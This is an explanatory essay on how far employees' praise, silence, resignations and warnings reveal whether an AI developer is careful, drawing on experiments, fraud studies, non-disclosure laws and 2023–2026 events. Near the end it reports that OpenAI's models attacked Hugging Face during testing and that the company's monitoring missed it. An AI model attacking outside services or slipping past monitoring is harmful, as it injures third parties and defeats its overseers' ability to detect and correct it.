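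Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs were about 7 percentage points apart, with each group leaning towards whatever helped its own case. Their confidence in the two sides' chances differed by about 6 points. Listening to the other side's arguments for an hour did not reliably narrow either gap, even though the debaters could name more opposing arguments afterwards. Most of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day.

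In two of the competitions, the researchers varied the prize for accuracy between 5 and 50 euros and found no clear effect. Debaters with more than the median years of debating experience showed less than half as much bias about facts as the others, but just as much about which side would win. The debaters' choice of charities to support hardly changed before the debate, so arguing for a position didn't change everything they cared about.

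The table compares these results with those of the earlier experiments in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The figures come from the review by Schwardmann and colleagues.

| Who took part | What they judged | Did accuracy pay? | Effect of their role, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 negotiators, 1995 | A fair settlement | Yes | 1.09 |
| 94 negotiators, 1995 | The judge's award | Yes | 0.93 |
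| Repeat of the 1995 experiment | A fair settlement | Yes | 0.65 |
| Repeat of the 1995 experiment | The judge's award | Yes | 0.39 |
| 900 online advisers, 2020 | What the client would prefer | No | 1.52 |
| 473 debaters | Factual statements | Yes | 0.26 |
| 473 debaters | Which side would win elsewhere | Yes | 0.23 |

On average, the effect among debaters was about a fifth as large as in seven laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may pick questions that leave plenty of room for bias, and that journals may prefer to publish large effects. The debating figure is probably the better guide to how much a few minutes of taking sides affects a skilled person, but no experiment has randomly assigned people to spend five years at a company.

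How much this bias should worry a reader depends on its size. Suppose that, without bias, 80% of a careful developer's staff and 40% of a careless one's would call their employer's safeguards adequate (these percentages are invented). Hearing this from one randomly chosen employee then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises a reader's confidence that the developer is careful from 50% to 67%. If bias adds 7 percentage points to both figures, the ratio falls only to about 1.85, and the reader's confidence still reaches 65%. But if years at the company turn half of all doubters into believers, the figures become 90% and 70%, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and the reader's confidence reaches only 56%.

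The size of the bias varied a great deal by topic. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average. Outsiders have no comparable measurement for a question such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, so they don't know how much bias to correct for.

The bias also affects people with nothing to sell. In the debates, both sides persuaded themselves to about the same extent. A campaigner who argues every day that AI companies are reckless, or a safety researcher whose job is to find dangers, may well come to believe their case more strongly than the evidence warrants.

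### Share options and silence about misreporting

Some employees see a problem clearly and still say nothing. One reason may be that they have a financial stake in the company. Companies often give staff share options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price and are worth more as the share price rises. If a company is inflating its profits, exposing this could wipe out the value of those options.

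*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined 663 American companies sued over their financial reports. During the alleged misreporting, they granted ordinary staff options worth 2.49% of their shares on average, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. Among the accused companies, those without a whistleblower had granted 2.44%, and those with one had granted 1.37%.

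According to Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud*, the study covered lawsuits from 1996 to 2011. Morris puts the excess in option grants at 14%, much less than the simple averages imply, perhaps because the 14% figure allows for other differences between companies. Grants fell by 32% after the misreporting stopped. This drop is more suggestive than a simple comparison of companies, because a company that had always been generous with options would have had no reason to cut back just then.

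Still, nobody assigned the options at random. In a discussion published alongside the study in the same journal, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects, and asked for research that could rule out other explanations. Rapid growth could be one. A fast-growing company may grant many options to attract recruits, and may also be tempted to exaggerate its profits to keep investors happy. It would then have both more options and more misreporting even if no manager meant to buy silence.

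The sample also includes only companies that somebody accused. If options work very well at keeping people quiet, the companies where they worked best would be missing, and the study could understate the effect. But if companies that grant many options attract more lawsuits for some other reason, the comparison could overstate it.

Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality* that accounting staff may have reasons to promote, discourage or thwart misreporting, depending partly on how strongly senior executives' contracts reward it. For example, an accountant with stock options might want to stop a fraud before it grows large enough to destroy the company.

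Morris also reports that whistleblowers came forward at only about 10% of the accused companies. This makes the absence of a whistleblower very weak evidence of honesty. If 90% of dishonest companies have no whistleblower and no honest company has one, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1. A reader who starts out thinking a company is 50% likely to be honest should move to about 53%. Going by these companies, it would not be surprising if none of a dishonest AI developer's thousands of employees had reported anything wrong.

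### What staff write when the law protects them

Contracts are a cheaper way to keep people quiet. A non-disclosure agreement is a promise to keep certain information secret. Companies use these agreements to protect trade secrets, but many are broad enough to cover complaints about the workplace, and they often come with a non-disparagement agreement. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, cite research finding that non-disclosure agreements covered 57% of American workers.

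Employees also have other reasons for caution. In *What's the Inside Scoop?*, Sockin and Sojourner (2023) studied Glassdoor, where staff review their employers. Job seekers valued negative information most, but it was also the riskiest for staff to supply. Reviewers who criticised their employer often hid details about themselves for fear of retaliation, which made their reviews less useful to readers.

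California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work, though New Jersey's law covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. Because these changes had nothing to do with how well companies were treating their staff, researchers could use them to measure how much the agreements matter. In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) used Glassdoor reviews to study what happened next. They compared industries where the agreements are common with industries where they are rarer, and the three states with states that had not changed their laws, so a trend that affected reviews everywhere would not have produced the result.

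The average employer's rating fell by about 6%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). For a company with 3.5 stars out of five, that is about a fifth of a star. Reviewers wrote about 8% more in the section for bad points and the same amount in the section for good points. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. In the 2022 working paper, the fall in ratings was slightly smaller, at about 5%.

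Sockin and colleagues think that after the laws changed, staff reported experiences they had previously kept to themselves. Workplaces themselves are unlikely to have become worse, since bad behaviour had just become harder to hide. Reviewers also became about 20% less likely to conceal details such as their job title, which suggests that they were less afraid. The working paper attributes 20 to 30% of the effect on ratings and concealment to news coverage of non-disclosure agreements around the time the laws passed, rather than directly to the legal protection.

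Ratings fell mostly at companies that already had low ratings, so the agreements had been helping worse employers more than better ones. The gap between high-rated and low-rated companies widened, and job seekers could tell them apart more easily.

Counting a developer's public critics can badly mislead when worried employees stay silent. Suppose two developers have 1,000 employees each, and 50 employees at the careful one and 200 at the careless one have serious concerns about safety. The careful developer lets its staff speak freely, and 40% of the worried employees do, which makes 20 critics. The careless developer binds its staff with strict contracts, and only 5% of the worried employees speak, which makes 10 critics, so the careful developer looks twice as bad to someone who counts critics.

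Releasing staff from such contracts could therefore be good evidence of care. The more bad stories staff have to tell, the more a company loses by letting them speak, so a release is harder for a careless company, as Spence's argument requires. The company could publish the wording. But the release would need to cover former staff and earlier contracts, as California's law did, because a careless company could otherwise free only new recruits, who haven't seen anything yet.

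### What staff know that outsiders don't

The Glassdoor study is also evidence that employees are worth listening to. Freeing them to speak made it easier to tell good employers from bad ones, which would not have happened if their reviews had expressed only loyalty or grumbling. Sockin and colleagues also found some evidence that complaints to the federal agencies for workplace discrimination and safety rose, and a formal complaint takes more effort than an online review.

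Companies would also have little reason to buy the silence of people who knew nothing. If Call and colleagues are right that misreporting companies used options to keep ordinary staff quiet, the managers must have thought those staff could expose them.

But employees know much more about some things than others. Everyone in an office can see how a manager treats people, while far fewer see the complete results of a biological-weapons test. An engineer who works on the chat product may know no more about those results than a careful reader of the published report. An employee's statement about safety is worth more if it's clear what information that person had access to.

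Direct knowledge may also limit bias, although none of these experiments tested this. The auditors judged problems chosen because the rules were unclear, and the debaters guessed at statistics they could not look up, so neither group had much firm information to limit its bias. An employee who says "we ran the test for three weeks and two people signed off on it" is describing something that either happened or didn't, whereas "our testing is thorough" leaves more room for the kind of bias that Moore and colleagues measured.

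### How far the findings carry over to AI developers

The bias found in the experiments probably also exists at AI developers, since it appeared among students, auditors and experienced debaters. Its size there is much less certain. The experiments gave people a side for an hour or so, while AI company employees choose their side, keep it for years and work with colleagues who chose it too. Many also own equity in the company. These differences could make the bias considerably stronger.

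Employees of AI developers also differ from the experiments' subjects in ways that could make them less biased. An agent in the valuation experiment lost $3 for a wrong guess, while an engineer who is wrong about a dangerous model could be among the people it harms. Some employees also join a developer because they are worried about AI, and look for problems from their first day. However, a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy made no clear difference to the debaters, and people can worry about AI in general and still overrate their own employer's precautions.

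AI staff also get little feedback that might correct them. Babcock and colleagues thought that negotiators could discover their bias only by going to trial repeatedly and losing more than they expected, and that even then they might blame the judges. A developer's staff may release many models without a disaster and conclude that their judgement is sound. But if each release had a one in a hundred chance of disaster, a careless team would still get through ten releases without one about 90% of the time.

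The evidence on stock options is harder to apply to AI developers. Inflated profits directly hold up a share price, so staff with options gain from what they would be exposing. Weak safety testing affects the value of a developer's shares less directly. Skipping tests can bring a product out sooner, but an accident could ruin the company, so staff with equity have some reason to want good tests. They are probably most tempted to stay quiet when the danger falls mostly on outsiders, or would show up only after they had sold their shares.

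The results on non-disclosure agreements apply more directly to AI developers, which also use these agreements. OpenAI once asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it. But the three state laws protect people who report unlawful conduct. A developer that tests its models superficially may not be breaking any law, so an employee who reports the poor testing could have less protection than one who reports harassment. The details of a safety test are also more likely to be genuine trade secrets, so it is harder for the employee to know what they can safely say.

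The lawsuit experiments suggest asking insiders to list the weakest points in their company's safety testing. Asking whether the company is careful invites the answer that their role has prepared them to give. The students in *Creating Convergence* listed the weaknesses in their own case before their expectations converged. A developer could ask its staff for such a list before each release and publish the answers. A careless developer could publish only harmless weaknesses, so outsiders would also need to know who wrote the list and whether management had edited it.

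## What current employees say, and who is left to say it

Current employees who vouch for an AI developer can be completely honest and still give outsiders little evidence. Working at a company gives people reasons to think well of it, and experiments suggest that people start to favour a side within minutes of joining it. People who distrust a developer also often never join it, or join and don't stay. So current staff would tend to favour the company even if working there had changed nobody's mind.

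### How much money staff have at stake

AI developers pay their staff partly in equity. Anthropic priced its first public share sale in November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, its outstanding staff options and stock units were worth about $232.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That averages $43.9 million for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees.

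A typical employee probably has much less than that, because the figure doesn't subtract what option holders must pay for their shares, and the earliest staff presumably hold far more than recent recruits. But someone with a tenth of the average would still lose about $44,000 on paper if the share price fell by 1%.

OpenAI's staff have already cashed out a good deal of their equity. They sold about $1.5 billion of shares in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and $7 billion by August 2026, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. In the latest sale, OpenAI itself bought the shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out by June at $14 billion.

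Employees who sell shares become more independent, since they have less to lose from bad news about the company. But when Anthropic's staff could sell earlier in 2026, they sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion in shares that investors had reportedly wanted to buy. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 suggests that some were waiting for a better price once the company went public.

The incentive is probably weaker at Google and Meta. Both were public companies with large advertising businesses long before the AI boom, so delaying one AI model should affect the value of an employee's shares less.

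### Whether equity or colleagues matter more

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models and the document that describes how they should behave. He wrote that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He was joining anyway because he thought that Anthropic probably did more good than harm and that he could help.

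In the public discussion that followed, critics asked why he was willing to take equity. One called refusing it a basic precaution for someone in his position, arguing that a person who evaluates Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training would be unsafe.

An Anthropic employee replied that equity had little effect on their own decisions. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. When they argued inside the company for something that would cost it money, they didn't notice their shares influencing them. They thought that friends and colleagues distort people's judgement far more, and that even a decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco could easily matter ten times as much as equity. Other influences they listed were a secure, high-status job, a reluctance to hurt people's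 feelings and the appeal of being in the know.

Another commenter objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had reason to be sceptical. The company-valuation experiment gives both some support, since the agents underestimated their own bias but the type of pay made no clear difference to that bias. But nobody has run that experiment with several million dollars at stake.

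Giving equity away doesn't remove the interest entirely. According to the employee, Anthropic matches early staff's equity donations three to one, on up to half of their holdings, and later recruits' donations one to one, on up to a quarter. An early employee who donates $1 million of shares therefore sends $4 million to charity, and if they care about the charity, they still have a reason to want the share price to rise. The employee acknowledged this bias but said their own shares hardly added to it, because colleagues had promised far more to similar causes.

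Carlsmith wrote that staff with equity lose money when they choose safety over sales, and could lose a great deal if their company dropped out of the AI race. This conflict of interest is worst among a company's leaders, who have the most equity and the most influence. He said that refusing equity would go a long way towards removing his own conflict, and that outsiders could see this.

Carlsmith also had reasons to accept the equity. He could give the money away, and he wanted security, freedom to change jobs and the means to help his family. Even without equity, a salary can create a similar bias. One commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000, which few people would risk lightly. Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider as he learned more about the job.

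He also raised the possibility of a developer paying its safety staff entirely in cash, at the same total value as everyone else's pay. This would be better evidence for outsiders than any employee's assurance that money doesn't sway them. A careless developer could afford the cash as easily as a careful one, but it would lose the benefit of having evaluators who profit when they approve a model. Colleagues would still influence the safety staff.

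### What staff may say in public

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company on what he could publish. He needs its approval for writing that is specifically about his work there. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also tells the communications staff what he plans to publish about AI. He still expected confidentiality, informal pressure and lack of time to limit him. The terms are fairly generous, but they restrict him most on the subject he will know best, how Anthropic decides what Claude should be like.

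Interviews can be more restricted than essays. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has said he thinks large companies generally let employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts if they trust them not to cause damaging headlines, and that their communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast before it comes out. Nanda tries to say only true things and to avoid topics where he can't say anything worthwhile. He advised audiences to assume that anyone representing a large company in public is not fully speaking their mind.

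A critic answered that this misleads people, who hear cheerful researchers discuss technical progress and conclude that the scientists have things under control. Nanda considers the rules ordinary corporate caution, not evidence that a company makes unsafe decisions. He thinks he does more good through his research and his influence inside the company than he could by speaking out. If he is right that careful and careless companies have much the same rules, a calm interview with an employee is almost no evidence of whether the company is careful.

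Some of the caution has no definite cause. A former OpenAI researcher in the same discussion remembered being afraid to speak publicly while working there, but often could not name anything worth fearing. The fear persisted even when the researcher was roughly indifferent about leaving.

### How responsible people can staff an irresponsible company

In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Kovařík points out that a company can't lose more than everything, so its shareholders would lose as much money in a bankruptcy as in the end of the world. Kovařík imagines a company choosing between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. A company that cared only about money would take the gamble, because a 10% chance of losing everything costs less on average than a certain loss of 20%.

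Almost no employee would want that. Kovařík's post describes mechanisms that could lead the company to do it anyway, even if nobody on the staff is bad and nobody plans it. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented on the post to say which of these mechanisms he recognised.

| Mechanism | How it works | Gao's impression of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selective hiring | The company ends up with people who underestimate the risk, or who are shy about speaking up | Very real, since many people who worry about extinction refuse to join |
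| Replacing dissenters | Each employee expects a more compliant successor, so refusing seems pointless | Almost nobody loses their job for caring about the risk, but people who feel sidelined leave |
| Splitting up information | Seeing the danger requires three facts, and three separate teams hold one each | Probably minor so far, though teams in any big company lose touch |
| Rewarding what helps the business | Safety teams get resources according to how much they help sales | Safety work gets a large boost if it improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure |

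Selective hiring can leave a company with staff who underestimate risk, even if every applicant is sincere. Suppose the true risk of some decision is 10%, and people's honest estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 20%. If only those who put the risk below 5% will work at the company, its staff will think on average that the risk is 2.5%, and an outsider who questioned each of them privately would find no lies.

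Gao added that most of his colleagues don't take the risk of extinction seriously, and that perhaps a majority don't really take the prospect of human-level AI seriously either. This didn't surprise him. He suggested that few people at Amazon have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones, because most people see their work as just a job. If so, an employee who says the company is handling the risk well may never have thought much about whether it is.

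Many current employees are also new. Gao wrote that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year since he arrived. In a company that doubles each year, at least half of the staff joined within the past year, so they have seen few model releases and have had little time to see whether the company keeps its promises.

These are one employee's impressions, and Gao labelled several of them as guesses. Kovařík's post was meant only to show that such a company could exist, and Kovařík allowed that the overall effect inside real developers might even be to encourage responsible behaviour.

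Employees can also think well of a risky decision by believing that a rival would do worse. Gao often heard colleagues say that if they didn't do the work, somebody else would. Another commenter described a more hopeful version, in which staff may think that keeping their company competitive makes the world safer, because a developer that stays in business can lobby for good laws and take cheap precautions that its replacement would skip. Carlsmith joined Anthropic partly because he felt worse about an AI industry without the company than with it.

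The argument could well be correct for one or two companies, but the commenter was worried because people at so many companies believe it. Staff at every developer can't all be right that theirs is more careful than average. The belief also changes what an employee means by "responsible", since a hurried release can seem responsible to someone who expects a reckless competitor to release first. An outsider who wants to know whether the testing was adequate should ask about the tests directly, because "we are doing this better than anyone else would" could be true of a company whose tests are poor.

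### From a thousand candidates to a few public voices

An invented example shows how much selection alone can skew what employees say publicly. A developer approaches 1,000 candidates, of whom half believe it is careful and half doubt it. 40% of the believers and 10% of the doubters join. Over the next few years, 5% of the believers and 40% of the doubters leave. Among those who remain, 20% of the believers and 5% of the doubters speak publicly about the company.

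| Group | Think the company is careful | Doubt it | Share with a favourable view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Those who join | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Those who stay | 190 | 30 | 86% |
| Those who speak publicly | 38 | 1 or 2 | about 96% |

Nobody in the example lies or changes their mind, yet an evenly divided group has turned into one that is almost unanimous.

In this example, believers are four times as likely as doubters to join, about 1.6 times as likely to stay, and four times as likely to speak. Together these multiply the odds of a favourable view by about 25. Departures attract the most attention from journalists, but they have a much smaller effect than two groups that don't make news, the people who never applied and the employees who keep quiet.

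Suppose a second developer has a worse reputation, so that only 30% of its 1,000 candidates think it is careful. If people join, leave and speak at the same rates as before, about 92% of those who speak publicly will be favourable. The gap between the two developers is 20 percentage points among candidates but less than five among the people who speak publicly. With only 25 to 40 people speaking at each company, chance could easily hide the smaller gap.

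A reader who knew the three rates could infer what the candidates thought from the 96% or the 92%. But developers don't publish how many people turned them down or why, and people who decline a job rarely announce it.

The remaining staff may still be right that the company is careful. The candidates who stayed away formed their doubts from outside, while the 200 believers who joined saw how the company worked, and 190 of them stayed. Selection makes the number of favourable voices a poor guide, because it would be high whether or not the company was careful. But selection doesn't make a particular employee's account of a particular test any less accurate.

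Some people also join because they are worried about AI. Carlsmith did, and he acknowledged a concern that Anthropic was attracting so many safety-minded researchers that they might all start to think alike. Anthropic's staff could therefore sound more alarmed than a competitor's because of who applies. Their alarm would then reflect the company's reputation among worried people, which may or may not match how carefully it tests its models.

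### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

The largest show of support by a developer's staff took place at OpenAI in November 2023. The company's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. In what Fortune (2025) called a "mass employee revolt", more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned after a chaotic week.

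Over 90% of OpenAI's staff, the people who knew the company best, were apparently ready to quit for Altman, and those who carried out the threat would have given up their equity. At first sight, this seems like strong evidence in his favour.

The employees who signed had good reason to think they wouldn't end up out of work. If the board gave in, nobody would have to leave, and if it didn't, the letter said Microsoft had positions for everyone. Staff also had a lot to lose if the company collapsed. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. For employees hoping to sell, signing was a low-risk way to protect the deal.

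The pending sale doesn't prove that people signed for the money. Many may have been loyal to Altman or angry that the board had explained so little, and others may have believed the company would do better work under him. Pressure from colleagues probably played a part too, since anyone missing from a list of 700 names in a company of 770 is conspicuous. But staff at a careless company would have had all of these motives too. If 95% of the staff would sign at a careful company and 85% at a careless one (both figures are invented), the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, and a reader who starts out 50% confident that the company is careful should move to 53%.

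The letter was also about how the board had behaved. It contained nothing about how OpenAI tested its models, and most signatories had probably never seen the full results of a dangerous-capability test. It is good evidence that staff wanted their company to survive and thought the board had handled the dismissal badly.

### When current staff sound the alarm

Current employees sometimes raise concerns in public. In July 2026, staff from several developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees had signed by September.

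Their signatures are weaker evidence of independence than they might seem. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, according to an earlier report in Fortune (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. The statement asks a government to act and accuses no employer of anything, so staff at a careless developer could have signed it just as safely.

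Even so, many of them withheld their names. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Some may simply value their privacy. But if nearly a quarter would not put their names to a statement that the heads of their own field had signed, named criticism of one's own employer must be much harder to obtain.

The same list has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The companies differ in size and in whom they attract, so these numbers don't show which company is more worried or more careful. Anthropic's 533 were about a tenth of its staff, based on its headcount two months later. The rest may have disagreed, been busy or not cared.

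Some signatories went further in their own comments. While working for one of the companies in the AI race, Gao wrote under his own name that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", meaning a point at which AI improves itself faster and faster.

In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who had also signed the statement, resigned with a much harsher warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and stayed in his job, then drew far more attention to the dispute by speaking out too. Fortune reports that Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe at close to 10%. Less than two months later Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a public share sale.

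If Hubinger holds equity, as most Anthropic staff presumably do, he was risking his own money. A participant in the discussion about Carlsmith had argued that this risk makes a warning more persuasive to colleagues, because the speaker can say they will share the loss. The participant thought it was less persuasive to the public, since many people assume AI companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are.

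A warning like Hubinger's is fairly good evidence that he is sincere and that Anthropic did not stop a senior employee from saying something alarming. It is much weaker evidence about how well Anthropic tests its models. An employee can believe that AI might kill everyone and still have a good reason to stay, if they also believe their company is handling the risk better than anyone else would.

### Surveys of developers' staff

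A confidential survey could reach the employees who never speak publicly. To be worth much, it would have to invite all staff or a random sample, and report how many replied. Published results from such surveys are scarce.

GovAI's *New Survey* does explain its method. The think tank wrote to 92 experts on the safety and governance of advanced AI, and 51 replied. It asked how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. The sample included academics and people from civil society as well as developers' staff. Because the statements were about what companies should do, a respondent's agreement doesn't show that their own company follows these practices.

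AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, has designed an anonymous survey for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI invites them to say whether they know of concerns that somebody could raise, what stops people from raising them and how their company deals with them. Coventry University's ethics board approved the questions. To keep out impostors without asking for names, AIWI included questions about the industry that only an insider should be able to answer. It plans to publish a report.

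People choose whether to take part, and employees with complaints are probably more likely to answer a group that helps with them, so the results may lean the opposite way from public statements. AIWI has said it will not compare or rank the companies. This gives respondents less reason to flatter or punish their employer, but the results won't help a reader tell a careful developer from a careless one.

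Developers also survey their own staff, and sometimes base safety claims on the answers. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk from automating research and development, because the model could not easily replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. By then the model was scoring near the top of most of Anthropic's tests for this ability. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the judgement was based mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

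Those 16 people had advantages over outsiders because they knew both the model and the job. But if one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could do the work, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them about 19% of the time. The respondents were also judging their employer's model, and they presumably owned part of the company. Answers from METR's staff after similar experience with the model would have been a useful comparison.

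A larger survey would reduce random error but not selection bias. In the example of the thousand candidates, if every current employee answered truthfully, a survey would find that 86% of them thought the company was careful. If it also included the 30 people who had left, the figure would fall to 80%. To find the original 50%, it would also have to include the 750 candidates who never joined.

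## What dissenting, departing and dismissed employees say

In the last section's hypothetical workforce, 30 people left the developer, and 20 of them doubted that it was careful. A journalist who interviewed all 30 would find that two-thirds had doubts, although only one in five of the 250 people who ever worked there did. Former employees are also an unrepresentative sample, biased in the opposite direction from the current employees who speak in public.

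An employee who criticises the company despite the risk of losing a job, shares or the goodwill of future employers probably means it. Praise carries no such risk, so it is weaker evidence of what an employee believes.

The number of critics is a poor guide to which developer is worse, because it depends on whom each company hired. Suppose one developer employs 500 people who worry about AI, and 2% of them resign in protest each year. A second developer employs only 20 such people and treats them so badly that 20% resign each year. The first company has ten resignations a year and the second has four, so the first gets more than twice as many bad headlines.

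### Exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. It told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, wouldn't sign and was prepared to lose all his equity. It was worth about $1.7 million, according to The New York Times, and he put it at roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

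After Vox revealed the terms that May, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause should not have been in the documents, he hadn't known about it and he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. OpenAI dropped the clause, released most former staff from their promises and let Kokotajlo keep his shares.

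Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, because he refused before he knew whether he would keep his equity. It is weaker evidence that he was right about OpenAI, since a sincere person can give up a lot of money for a mistaken belief.

Altman may also have been right that OpenAI never enforced the clause. But the clause could still deter criticism, because employees deciding whether to sign couldn't have known that the company would back down. The small number of former employees who criticised OpenAI before May 2024 therefore partly reflected the contract, not just their opinion of the company.

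In June 2024 a group of insiders published an open letter asking AI companies to protect employees who raise concerns. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and had an anonymous "integrity hotline". Even a careless developer could afford a hotline, so figures on how many people had used it and what the company changed as a result would be more informative.

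Senator Charles Grassley wrote to OpenAI about its non-disclosure agreements, citing a letter that whistleblowers had sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, on 1 July 2024. Two other lawmakers, Warren and Trahan, wrote to Altman about a "discrepancy" between his public comments and reports of how OpenAI had acted. OpenAI said that its policy protected whistleblowers and that the company had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

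Anthropic had used such terms too. In mid-2024 someone alleged on the forum LessWrong that some of the company's former staff had signed non-disparagement agreements that they weren't allowed to mention. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed that some severance agreements had contained the terms. He said that the company had begun removing them in June, that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

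Anthropic's terms seem to have been milder, because severance pay is extra money, whereas OpenAI's staff stood to lose something they already owned. But outsiders learned of both companies' terms only because someone disclosed them. Neither company had mentioned these contracts when it told the public it welcomed debate about safety.

### The resignations of 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic left publicly within about a week of each other in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in an open letter that "the world is in peril" from AI and several other crises, and that he had often seen how hard it was to act on one's values. Anthropic thanked him for his work and said he had not been in charge of its safeguards as a whole.

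Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in The New York Times that people tell the chatbot intimate things, and that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit them. OpenAI had said that advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers.

These two resignations are hard to use as evidence about safety testing. Sharma's letter didn't describe a particular test or decision, so a reader can't check it. Hitzig's complaint was specific, but it concerned a business plan OpenAI had announced, and an outsider could have made much the same argument.

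Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Neither company immediately answered a request for comment, though Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

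Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reported that it would have vested, meaning become his to keep, only two months later. The timing matters more than the sacrifice alone because someone who wanted both the money and the publicity could have waited until then and posted the same words.

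Coxon's statements are harder to assess. He told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." That is a plausible inference about how pressure affects a company, but it doesn't give an example of anyone cutting corners. A reader who fully trusts Coxon learns that a well-placed researcher found the race frightening, but learns much less about how Anthropic tests its models.

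Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic team leader who had spoken out while staying in his job, supplied some of what was missing. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger leads a team working to make such a plan possible, so he should know whether one exists, and he had an obvious reason to say that it did.

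### The emails about monitoring

Later that month, The New York Times reported on internal OpenAI messages it had seen. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees had emailed top executives to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to Business Standard's short version of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new security measures.

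Business Standard's version includes no response from OpenAI, but the company had already acknowledged that its monitoring missed the attack. That supports the employees on the main point but doesn't establish why executives accepted the risk.

Emails that employees wrote before anyone knew what would happen are better evidence of what they thought at the time than their later memories. A researcher who says "I always thought the monitoring was weak" may have formed that opinion only after learning what happened.

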